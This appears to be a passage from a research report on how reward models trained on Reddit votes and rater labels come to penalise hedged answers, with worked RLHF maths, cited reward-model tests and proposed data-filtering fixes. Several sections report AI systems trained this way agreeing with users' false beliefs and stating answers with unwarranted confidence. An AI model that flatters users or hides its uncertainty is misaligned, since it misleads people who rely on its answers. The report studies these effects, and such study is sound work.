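A positive result would show that hedging helps predict votes, but not whether hedged comments get more or fewer of them. Researchers would have to check the direction separately, and for each forum. If hedged comments get fewer votes on legaladvice but more on changemyview, hedging might provide no usable information to a model that can't distinguish the forums.

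A large penalty for hedging could also fall below the 0.01-bit threshold. Suppose 12% of pairs differ clearly in hedging, the same share in which Movva and colleagues' feature for definitive answers was active, and the plain comment wins 65% of them. Hedging then provides 0.066 bits of information per pair in that group, but only 0.12 × 0.066, or about 0.008 bits, when averaged across the dataset. The effect would count as negligible, yet a reward model could learn the full penalty from those pairs and apply it to every hedge.

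### From a 65% win rate to a hedge penalty

In the hypothetical forum from the previous section, plain answers beat hedged ones 65% of the time only because they were right more often. Suppose a reward model trains on those votes but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the answers don't differ in any other useful way. The best it can do is give every plain answer one score and every hedged answer a score that is lower by some amount d. As in the first section's example, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability, σ(d), equals the share of wins, here 0.65. Solving for d gives:

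d = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

The voters ignored tone, but the reward model takes 0.62 off the score of every hedged answer. Pairs in which both answers are plain or both are hedged don't affect this number, because d cancels out of the difference between the two answers' scores.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, a reward model scores one group of responses higher on average than another exactly when the first group's average log-odds of beating the second are positive. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result also applies to hedging.

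Average log-odds and average win rates can favor different styles. Suppose one hedged answer is compared with ten plain ones. Nine of the plain answers beat it 60% of the time, and the tenth, which gives dangerous advice, beats it only 1% of the time. Plain answers win 54% of these contests on average, but their average log-odds are −0.09. A reward model that can detect the dangerous advice will score that answer so low that the plain answers average below the hedged one. A model whose only input is whether an answer is hedged or plain will learn a hedge penalty of about 0.16 from the same votes.

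### How training amplifies the penalty

Developers commonly train a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training. The training objective subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ, from the average reward. A smaller β makes it cheaper to move away from the reference model. The optimum has a known form, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis:

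new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For two versions of one answer, with and without a hedge, dividing one probability by the other removes the unknown constant:

new odds of plain to hedged = old odds × exp(d / β)

If the reference model is equally likely to write either version and β is 0.2, the new odds of plain over hedged wording are exp(0.62 / 0.2), or about 22 to 1. The language model then hedges about 4% of the time instead of 50%.

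The table shows how the result depends on β and on the win rate the reward model learned from. The first row uses the small penalty estimated for tentative Reddit posts, and the second uses the rough win rate for definitive comments. Applying either figure to hedged answers assumes that the reward model learns the whole difference as a penalty for hedging.

| Plain answers' win rate | Reward gap | Hedged share if β = 1 | If β = 0.2 | If β = 0.1 |
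|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8% | 0.03 | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| 54% | 0.16 | 46% | 31% | 17% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |

With β = 1, the language model hedges exactly as often as hedged answers win. With a smaller β, it exaggerates the voters' preference. As the 54% row shows, a difference that is hard to detect in votes can become obvious in a language model's writing.

How much training reduces hedging also depends on how often the reference model hedges. With a gap of 0.62 and β = 0.2, a reference model that hedges 99% of the time would still hedge 82% of the time after training, while one that hedges 10% of the time would nearly stop.

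Best-of-N sampling can have a similar effect because it picks the plain version however small the gap in reward. Suppose the language model writes four versions of an answer that are otherwise equal, and each has a 50% chance of containing a hedge. The system then returns a hedged answer only when all four are hedged, which happens one time in 16.

Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of amplification on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the claim that a reward gap can change behaviour, but the experiment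 didn't test hedging or isolate the effect of vote-derived labels.

### Why dropping the hedge is enough

On the hypothetical forum, plain wording was a sign of knowledge, but a language model can drop its hedges without learning anything.

Suppose a language model starts with the same habits as the forum's writers. Half its answers are plain and right 80% of the time, and the other half are hedged and right 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 65%. If training removes every hedge but doesn't change the claims, the model's plain answers will be right 65% of the time instead of 80%.

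Removing the hedge from an answer raises its reward by 0.62. Correcting a wrong claim does not raise the reward, because this reward model can't detect the correction.

### When the reward model can recognize right answers

The factor of 22 depends on four assumptions: the reward model has unlimited data, it has no sign of correctness except the wording, its penalty applies equally to new text, and training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues point out that in practice reward models learn from limited comparisons and training only approximates the optimum. Either limitation could change the result.

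Reward models also encode some facts, which may include the capital of Mauritania. They have no data on what happened in a particular user's oven, so the assumption about correctness is more realistic for some questions than for others.

If the reward model identifies every correct answer, the penalty in this example disappears. The forum's voters split evenly between plain and hedged answers that are equally correct, so wording no longer helps predict their votes. The reward gap is zero, and training leaves the odds of hedging unchanged. Correct answers now get a higher reward. But this reward model gives "I think it's the yeast" and "It's the yeast" the same score however likely the language model is to be right, so it doesn't teach calibrated confidence either.

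Partial knowledge of which answers are right helps more with some pairs than with others. Suppose the reward model classifies 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly. Of the answers it classifies as right, 94% of the plain ones and 80% of the hedged ones are right. When it classifies both answers in a pair as right, the plain one wins 57% of the time. The reward gap falls to 0.28, and training shifts even odds to about 4 to 1 in favor of the plain answer, instead of 22 to 1.

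Among answers that look wrong, 50% of the plain ones and 20% of the hedged ones are right. This 30-percentage-point difference is the same as in the forum as a whole, so the plain answer still wins 65% of the time and the odds still become 1 to 22. The penalty for hedging therefore remains strongest for answers that the reward model already rates as likely wrong, where a warning to the reader would often be appropriate.

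These calculations assume that voters ignore tone. If voters mark down hedges, so that plain answers win 54% of pairs in which both answers are equally correct, even a reward model that identifies every right answer will learn to score plain answers 0.16 higher than equally correct hedged ones. With β = 0.2, equal odds of a hedged and a plain answer then become about 1 to 2.2.

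## How reward models score hedged answers

Researchers can test how a reward model treats hedging by scoring the same answer with and without a hedge. This isolates the effect of the hedge better than human votes or ratings do, because the answers people choose between nearly always differ in content as well as wording. These tests have found that hedges lower the score, often by a lot, but none of the tests described below used a reward model known to have been trained on forum votes.

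### One answer, scored twice

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

The researchers used about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, GSM8K-MC covers school mathematics, and BigBench covers a mix of reasoning tasks. PlausibleQA contains factual questions, and the researchers kept the three most plausible wrong answers to each. They worded every answer two ways, plainly ("The answer is…") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

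They argue that a reward model with some ability on a task should rank the four possible combinations in this order, with ties allowed:

1. Correct and plain
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and plain

This order makes hedging worthwhile only when the answer is likely to be wrong. If a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer by one point and raises the score of a wrong answer by one point, a language model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average by hedging, and one with a 30% chance gains 0.4. If a hedge lowers the score by a point in both cases, the model does best by never hedging, even when its answer is probably wrong.

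The results were close to that second case. The table averages the four benchmarks, counting each equally.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
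| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

An ideal reward model would reach at least 50% in the first column. All five fell well short, so they usually scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones.

The last column shows what happens when only the correct answer is hedged. The five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from about 66% when both answers were plain to about 44%, which is worse than chance. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest drop, but it was already right only about half the time when both answers were plain.

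Length is unlikely to explain the penalty, although the hedge adds seven words. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. This lowered the accuracy of the four newer reward models by 7.5 to 25 points, generally less than the seven-word hedge did. OpenAssistant's model gave hedged answers lower scores even though it scored the longer solutions higher.

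The wording of the hedge may matter more. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses strong doubt. In the reliance experiment described in the first section, participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's". A reward model might penalize a mild hedge like "I think" much less, and forum commenters are more likely to use that kind.

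### Does it matter whether the reward model can find the right answer?

Voters in the previous section's imaginary forum ignored tone, so a reward model that recognized every correct answer had no reason to penalize hedges. In relevant work, Fein and colleagues split questions by whether a reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. For each group, they then compared the plain and hedged versions of the correct answer.

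A reward model should score the plain version higher on questions it gets right. On questions it gets wrong, a higher score for the hedged version would be reasonable, because the model can't identify the answer. The leading Skywork model treated the two groups almost alike. It scored the plain version higher in 93 to 100% of cases in the first group, depending on the benchmark, and in 87 to 100% in the second.

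AllenAI's model did much better on one benchmark, PlausibleQA. There it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. It was also the only model to score hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones on any benchmark, which it did in 63% of cases on PlausibleQA. But on the mathematics questions, it scored the plain version higher more than 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. How well a reward model scores hedges can therefore depend heavily on the kind of question.

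In a second test, the researchers used labels instead of hedges. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and noted which label earned the highest score. They checked whether higher labels won more often on questions that the reward model got right. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.35 for the leading Skywork model, 0.27 for AllenAI's and almost exactly zero for OpenAssistant's.

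The better models' scores therefore contain some information about when confidence is justified, even though little of it shows up in the hedge test. This may be why the researchers could remove most of the hedge penalty by editing the reward models' internal representations, as a later section describes.

### Plain statements beat strengtheners too

The test of five models compared hedged answers with plain ones, so it can't show whether reward models favour words like "definitely". Two years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had tested hedged, plain and confident answers on the same OpenAssistant model. They gave it 183 question-and-answer pairs about national capitals, wording the answers with 30 phrases that language models often use, such as "I think it's".

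Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Adding a strengthener lowered the average reward by 3.2 points, and adding a hedge lowered it by 5.9. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5.9 means a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain version to the hedged one.

Adding assertive language to the plain statements lowered their score, though the strengthened answers still scored 2.7 points higher than the hedged ones. Without the plain statements for comparison, that gap would have looked like a reward for assertive language.

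The reward model scored plain and strengthened answers more than three points apart, although participants in the same study relied on them about equally often. Reward models learn which text people chose, so the gap may arise because people believe "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" but find it a clumsy way to answer a question.

The two studies give different pictures of how severely this reward model penalizes hedging. In the earlier one, hedged answers about capitals scored so far below plain ones on average that a hedged answer should almost never win. In the later one, hedged wrong answers beat plain wrong ones in 27 to 39% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The studies used different questions and phrases, and either difference could explain the gap. The penalty measured on one-line answers about capitals is therefore a poor guide to the penalty on other text, such as long comments.

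### A small imbalance in the training data

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in four datasets used to train OpenAssistant's model: the WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, and a set of synthetic instruction-following pairs. They counted hedges and strengtheners in the chosen and rejected texts.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
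|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and strengtheners were both slightly more common in rejected texts, although the researchers had expected strengtheners to be more common in chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The data therefore support a penalty for hedges but not a reward for strengtheners.

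Like the studies of votes, these counts don't control for content, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong or unhelpful. The counts show what a reward model could learn from the labels, but not what the raters disliked.

The imbalance is also tiny. About 47% of the texts that contained a hedge were the chosen ones. The conversion used for the forum examples in the previous section turns this into a reward gap of 0.12, about a fiftieth of the 5.9 points that the reward model took off for hedged answers about capitals.

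Several things could explain such a large difference. In a text of several paragraphs, one "probably" has little effect on whether a rater chooses it, but in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" the hedge makes up most of the reply. Replies that begin with "I'm not sure" may also often fail to answer the question, so a reward model that learned to mark down non-answers could give low scores to replies with that opening even when an answer follows. Or the scores may be unreliable for one-line replies, if the training data contained few of them.

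Tentative wording seems to have only a small effect on Reddit scores, but a reward model trained on those scores could still penalize hedges heavily. OpenAssistant's reward model severely penalized some kinds of text even though the corresponding pattern in its labels was faint.

### Raters object most to replies that don't answer

Raters in several datasets seem to dislike evasion more than doubt. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic replies did better across the datasets they analysed. In Community Alignment, where people compared replies in conversations about values, being direct and on-topic raised a reply's win rate by 36 percentage points, while telling users that the answer depended on their preferences and circumstances changed it by one point.

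Other results fit this pattern. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. In Anthropic's data, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by 7 points. The feature most relevant to hedging in that data lowered it by 14 points, but this feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, so the drop can't be attributed to hedging alone. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, lists a dislike of uncertainty among the preferences that could lead to undesirable behaviour in language models.

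Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, separated refusals from warnings. They reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different replies to the same prompt. They also adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where the reply appeared on the screen.

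An increase of one standard deviation in refusal or disclaimer language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. The same increase in caution language was associated with a change of 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. Length had a larger effect than either, at 5.56 points.

These figures are based on two word lists. The refusal list contains phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot provide", and the caution list contains phrases such as "consult a", "risk" and "it is important to note". Neither includes "I think" or "probably", so the study has no direct result on ordinary hedges. It does show that people gave lower ratings to replies that declined or disclaimed, and that they didn't mind warnings.

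The refusal penalty was also smaller in conversations about controversial topics, possibly because some people thought it appropriate for a chatbot to hold back there. If so, raters' reactions depend on whether the restraint suits the question, and they might mind a hedge less on a difficult medical question than on the capital of France.

Fein and colleagues tested hedges that were always followed by an answer, and most of the reward models penalized them heavily. If the raters whose judgments trained those models objected mainly to non-answers, the models also penalize replies that raters might have accepted. The available data can't confirm this, because none of the studies asked raters to compare the same answer with and without a hedge.

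### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to label preferences, as with the GPT-4 ratings in UltraRM's training data. If a judge model marked down hedged answers, a reward model trained on its labels could learn to do the same with no human rater involved.

There is little evidence on how reward models score hedged answers. In their review of earlier research, Chen and colleagues report that automatic evaluators favour longer responses, and that human and model judges share several biases. A shared preference for length doesn't establish that both also score hedged answers lower, though that would be unsurprising.

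Judge models can detect hedging. Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty a response expressed, from 1 to 10, in pairs where their correction had changed which response a reward model ranked first. The newly favoured responses averaged 3.29 and the previously favoured ones 2.40. Because GPT-5.1 wasn't choosing the better answer, its ratings don't show whether it would have penalised a response for expressing uncertainty.

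Researchers could test with little effort whether a judge model penalizes hedging. They could ask it to compare plain and hedged versions of thousands of answers, in both orders, then repeat the test with an instruction to ignore tone. If the instruction removed the penalty, developers could correct machine-made labels far more easily than votes people have already cast.

### Before and after preference training

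If reward models penalize hedges, training a language model with one should make it hedge less. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a version that OpenAI had also trained with human preferences. They asked each one to answer questions and express its confidence. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, but the third used more strengtheners.

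The prompts probably explain why this seems to conflict with the reward scores, which were lower for strengtheners than for plain statements. When a prompt asks a model to express confidence, a plain statement doesn't meet the request, so a strengthener is the next-best option. Without such a prompt, the nine chat models tested added a marker of confidence to only about 5% of their answers. This explanation assumes that OpenAI's reward model scored the three wordings in roughly the same order as OpenAssistant's, which the study didn't test.

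The researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words, to its maximum. The models still used more strengtheners than hedges, so users can't easily undo the tendency by changing this setting.

The same reversal appears between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of votes. Part of Llama 2's reward data came from forum votes, but about half the comparisons came from Meta's own annotators, and Meta fine-tuned the chat version on example conversations before using any reward model.

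That fine-tuning alone could cause the reversal. Ulmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets, and strengtheners outnumbered hedges in three of them. The imbalance is modest, because most of the markers in three of the four datasets were neutral or ambiguous. Still, a language model that imitates such examples could become more assertive without any preference labels.

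The change in Llama 2 is therefore consistent with a penalty learned from votes, a penalty learned from annotators, or no learned penalty. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retraining the reward models with and without the forum data, then training the same language model with each.

### Whose labels the tested models learned from

The two studies identify the training data for only one of the five reward models, OpenAssistant's, and none of its four datasets has labels from forum votes. Two of the datasets, the WebGPT comparisons and OpenAI's summaries, contain material from Reddit, but paid raters labeled both.

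For the Skywork and AllenAI models, Fein and colleagues say only that the developers curated the data to remove a preference for long answers. The data could include some forum votes, but even then the results couldn't show how much of the penalty came from them.

Labels aren't the only influence on how reward models score hedges. The three Skywork models share a training process but start from different language models, and their accuracy losses ranged from 23.1 to 30.6 points. SteamSHP starts from another language model, a version of T5, so if it penalized hedges less than the Skywork models did, the explanation could be Reddit votes or its base model.

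Reddit voters and raters may not penalize hedges equally, since their preferences differ on other features of style. Movva and colleagues found that informal language and jokes helped comments on Reddit but counted against replies in Anthropic's data and in PRISM. The effect of definitive wording also differed between Reddit and PRISM.

People also expect different things from a stranger and a chatbot. A commenter who writes "I think it's the yeast, but I've only baked a few loaves" tells readers how much experience they have. Similar wording from a chatbot may look like a disclaimer the developer added. Reddit voters might therefore tolerate hedges more than chatbot users do, but that is only a guess so far.

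### How to test a reward model trained on votes

None of these studies tested SteamSHP for a hedge penalty. The result would be useful in practice because *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used the smaller SteamSHP to judge language models in 2026.

SteamSHP compares two responses directly, so an easy first test would be to give it "It's the yeast" and "I think it's the yeast" as answers to the same question, then swap their order to cancel any preference for the first or second position. But SteamSHP learned from crowdworkers' choices as well as Reddit votes, so the test couldn't show which of the two caused any penalty for "I think".

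A better experiment would keep the texts fixed and change only the labels. Researchers would take a set of SHP pairs and pay raters to choose the better comment in each, without showing them the scores. They would then train three reward models from the same language model:

| Reward model | Labels | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Original SHP labels | The penalty after training on votes |
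| Raters | Paid raters' choices on the same pairs | The penalty after training on raters' choices |
| Shuffled | Random labels | Any penalty that comes from the language model or the training process |

WebGPT's 19,578 comparisons show that a well-funded laboratory can afford to relabel comments on a useful scale. The voters and the raters would have judged the same comments, so any difference between the first two models would have to come from the labels or from chance. Repeating the training several times would show how much chance contributes.

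All three models would then score the same correct and wrong test answers in plain, hedged and strengthened versions. A fourth version would begin with a neutral phrase as long as the hedge, such as "on your question", to measure the effect of extra words. The answers should include both single sentences and long explanations, because the results for OpenAssistant's model suggest that the penalty may depend heavily on the type of text. The hedges should range from "I think" to "I'm not entirely sure".

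The 8-point effect of definitive answers on Reddit corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.16, and the 14-point effect of uncertainty and deflection in Anthropic's data corresponds to about 0.28. If reward models learned exactly these patterns and applied them to every hedge, models trained on votes would penalize hedging a little over half as much as models trained on crowdworker data. This prediction is rough because both features cover more than hedging, and OpenAssistant's model penalized hedged answers about capitals far more than one would expect from the counts in its training data. The true figure for votes could be close to zero or several times larger than 0.16.

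If the model trained on real votes penalized hedges and the one trained on shuffled votes didn't, that would be the first direct support for the argument's fourth premise as it applies to votes. If both penalized hedges equally, the votes would not be the cause. If neither did, the premise would fail for this dataset, although a larger one might still contain enough examples for a model to learn the penalty.

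The experiment wouldn't show why voters preferred the plain comments. Learning that would still require the matched pairs of equally correct comments described earlier. Researchers could add them at low cost by having experts grade a few thousand of the relabelled comments, then training only on pairs in which both are correct.

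## Filtering and reweighting vote-derived pairs

Developers who already have vote-derived pairs can drop some or change how much each counts in training. This takes little work, because nobody has to reread the comments or check whether they are right. Researchers have tried several such corrections on SHP, mostly to predict preferences better or to get better responses. The corrections would also affect what reward models learn about hedging, and some could increase the penalty for it.

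### Keeping only clear wins

Stanford suggests training only on SHP pairs with a large score ratio, such as 2 or more, and limiting how many pairs come from one post. It used a limit of five in its own test. The raspberry pair described earlier, with 340 points to 166, just passes the ratio test. A pair with 4 points to 2 also passes, but one with 300 to 200 fails, even though its lead depends on far more votes.

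The cap limits how often the same comment appears in the training pairs. A post with 50 comments could supply up to 1,225 pairs, with each comment appearing in as many as 49. A model can then memorise a popular comment instead of learning what made it popular.

Stanford tested both filters together on askculinary. The model trained on the smaller, filtered dataset was more accurate on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, and about as accurate on the rest. The test doesn't show which filter helped. It also measures only how well the model predicts votes, so a model that learned the voters' biases more thoroughly would count as an improvement.

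The ratio threshold would probably increase any penalty for hedging. Suppose each pair contains a plain comment and a hedged one, and we measure the plain comment's lead in doublings, so that a score ratio of 4 is a lead of two doublings. If these leads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, plain comments win 54% of all pairs. The threshold keeps the 62% of pairs whose scores differ by at least a factor of two, and plain comments win 55.7% of those.

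The threshold removes near-ties, where the winner is almost random, so any steady influence on votes, accuracy as much as tone, shows up more clearly in the remaining pairs. In this example, the reward gap rises from 0.16 to 0.23. With β = 0.2, training would then shift the odds of a hedged versus a plain answer from even to about 1 to 3.1, instead of 1 to 2.2.

The cap on pairs per thread is less likely to matter for hedging. It stops one thread with a very popular comment saying "definitely" from supplying hundreds of pairs, but it would not remove a penalty on hedging that appears across thousands of threads.

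### How herding produces large ratios

Anthropic applied a similar rule to paid raters' choices. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences when it trained its 2022 reward models. A crowdworker's reported strong preference reflects one person's opinion, but a large score ratio on Reddit can also build up from a small early lead.

If two equally good comments both start at 1 point and 100 voters each choose one by tossing a coin, one comment ends up with at least twice the other's score in about one thread in a thousand. If each voter instead chooses a comment with a probability proportional to its current score, this happens in 67% of threads. The first voter is equally likely to choose either comment, but the second chooses the one that now has 2 points two times in three. Under this rule, every split of the 100 votes, from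 100–0 to 0–100, is equally likely.

Herding in the experiments described earlier was much weaker than this, but Reddit's ranking adds to any early lead. In some of the pairs that pass the threshold, the higher-scoring comment will therefore have been lucky rather than clearly better.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove both influences from votes on Stack Exchange. They model each vote in the order in which it arrived:

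chance that a vote is positive = σ(quality + a × share of positive votes so far + b × relative length + k / (1 + rank))

They then estimate how people would have voted if every answer had the same position and the same earlier votes. Suppose two answers have three upvotes each, but one got them at the top of the page and the other in second place. The method rates the answer in second place higher, because votes are harder to get there. Rankings based on these estimates matched GPT-4o's quality judgments more closely than the sites' own rankings did.

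The method needs the history of votes, so it can't be used on SHP, which records only final scores. Developers could use it on Stack Exchange pairs, but it would not remove any dislike of hedging from the data, because "quality" here still measures popularity, as it did in Stoddard's model.

### The length filter

A filter can also target a feature of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in length between two comments helps predict which one wins in SHP. They removed every pair in which one comment was twice as long as the other, which cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses without a separate reward model.

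After the researchers discarded 45% of the pairs, the trained model's responses averaged 56.6 words, compared with 108.8 without the filter. Its preference accuracy, meaning how often it gave the comment that voters preferred in a test pair a higher probability than the other, fell by only 0.11%.

Part of that change could come from having less data. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a random sample of 110,000 pairs for this experiment, although they did compare against a random sample when filtering Anthropic's harmlessness data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) includes this check. The researchers trained on three random samples the same size as their filtered data and averaged the results. Their full method, which combined filtering with weighting, beat the random samples, so a smaller dataset alone could not explain its advantage.

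The length filter might also change how often a language model hedges, but the direction is hard to predict because length can either mask a penalty for hedging or be mistaken for one.

### A hedge-matched filter

The same idea could apply to hedging, but the exact rule wouldn't work because many comments contain no hedges, and a ratio to zero is undefined. A simpler rule is to keep a pair only if both comments contain hedges or neither does.

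In the hypothetical forum from earlier sections, plain answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50% of the time. If half the answers are hedged and the pairs form at random, the filter has this effect:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | One answer right, the other wrong | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 25% | 32% | Keeps |
| Both hedged | 25% | 50% | Keeps |
| One plain, one hedged | 50% | 50% | Drops |

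The filter drops half the data, including every pair that compares plain wording with hedged wording. It also drops 55% of the pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, the only pairs from which a reward model could learn to favour correct answers.

On real Reddit data, the filter could remove a much smaller share of pairs. Movva and colleagues' feature for definitive answers was active in 12% of their pairs. If the same share of SHP's pairs differed clearly in hedging, the filter would leave about 339,000 of the 385,563.

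Dropping the mixed pairs may not entirely remove the penalty for hedging. The effect of hedging cancels out in the remaining pairs, so their labels provide no information about it. The reward model may still score hedged answers lower because of the language model it started from, or because hedges resemble something else that voters disliked.

The filter also depends on recognising hedges. Word lists miss warnings such as "I've never baked rye in my life", so mixed pairs with these warnings would stay in the data. If voters prefer the other comment in 65% of those pairs, a reward model can still learn the full penalty for this kind of warning and perhaps extend it to "I think".

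Balancing the mixed pairs would keep more data. In every 100 mixed pairs, the plain answer wins 65 and the hedged answer wins 35. Randomly dropping 30 of the plain answers' wins leaves 35 of each and keeps 85% of the whole dataset. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones then learns no penalty for hedging.

But a reward model that recognises correct answers would learn the opposite bias. Before balancing, plain and hedged answers split the wins evenly when both were right. Balancing removes 30 of every 65 wins for plain answers, including some from these pairs, so hedged answers now win 65% of the pairs in which both are right. This turns the penalty of 0.62 into a bonus of the same size. To balance the data correctly, developers would have to balance pairs of equal correctness separately, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

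The hedge-matched filter is still a proposal. A fair test would train one reward model on the filtered pairs and another on a random sample of the same size, then use both to score plain and hedged versions of the same answers.

### Turning vote counts into soft labels

Developers can also keep every pair but treat the narrow wins as less certain. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the usual label, which counts the winner as preferred with probability 1, with an estimate based on the two scores:

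p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the comments' scores, and c is a constant that pulls the estimate towards 0.5. The formula comes from treating the scores as votes between the two comments, starting from the assumption that either could be the favourite. Cho and colleagues set c to 1. For a comment with 101 points against one with 9, p is 102/112, or 0.91.

Training then minimises this loss, where Δ is the difference between the two rewards:

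loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = ln((v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)). The reward model therefore learns to predict approximately the logarithm of a comment's score.

| Scores | Soft label | Reward gap at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 21 and 9 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 14 and 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 and 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

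The pair with 21 and 9 points comes from an explainlikeimfive thread in SHP about why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. The 21-point comment says that nerves are unevenly distributed and tells the reader to look up the details. The 9-point comment begins "Your head (probably) has hair on it" and explains how hair delays the heat. A standard label records only that the brief, unhedged comment is better, while the soft label gives it a 0.69 probability of being better.

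Soft labels can shrink or enlarge a hedge penalty. On the hypothetical forum, plain answers win 65% of mixed pairs, and standard labels turn this into a penalty of 0.62. If every win in those pairs is by 14 points to 9, the average soft label for the plain answer is 0.53, and the penalty falls to 0.12. But all the other differences shrink too, so a developer who compensates with a smaller β would bring the penalty back. If plain answers win by 101 to 9 and hedged answers win by 15 to 14, the average is 0.76 and the penalty grows to 1.16.

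This has happened with length. In SHP, the preferred comments in lopsided pairs were about 15% longer than those in close pairs, and Cho and colleagues found that their method produced longer responses than standard methods did. If hedged comments tend to lose by wide margins, the method would probably also reduce hedging.

The formula also treats scores of 101 and 9 as the choices of 110 independent people, although Reddit's voters didn't choose between the two comments and could see how others had voted. A larger c would allow for this. With c = 30, the soft label for 101 and 9 drops from 0.91 to 0.77. But when Cho and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 100, c = 1 produced the best language model.

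Their results suggest that treating labels as uncertain matters more than using vote counts to set how uncertain each label is. They trained LLaMA 7B on SHP and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its responses to 805 general prompts with those it gave before preference training. With standard DPO, the trained model won 32.7% of the comparisons. It won 52.1% when the researchers assumed every label had a 30% chance of being wrong, and 55.4% with soft labels from votes. For a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, soft labels raised the win rate from 55.9% to 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

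Llama 2's developers used preference strength to set a margin, which they subtracted from the reward difference inside the loss so that the model had to score clearly different responses further apart. Lambert reports that this has not become standard practice and that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. If hedged responses tend to lose by lopsided votes, margins based on vote ratios would also enlarge the penalty on hedging.

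### Letting another model choose the pairs

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* replaces most of the original labels. The researchers train a small reward model on 30% of the pairs. It then relabels the other 70%, and each pair gets a weight based on the difference between its two scores:

weight = 2 × (σ(score difference) − 0.5)

A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. A larger language model then trains on the new labels, and pairs with higher weights affect it more.

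The idea came from an experiment on Anthropic's data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about did better than one trained on all the crowdworkers' labels. A separate reward model preferred the first model's responses to those of its starting version 66.9% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the second. Weighting all the pairs instead of choosing a cutoff raised the first figure to 72.7%.

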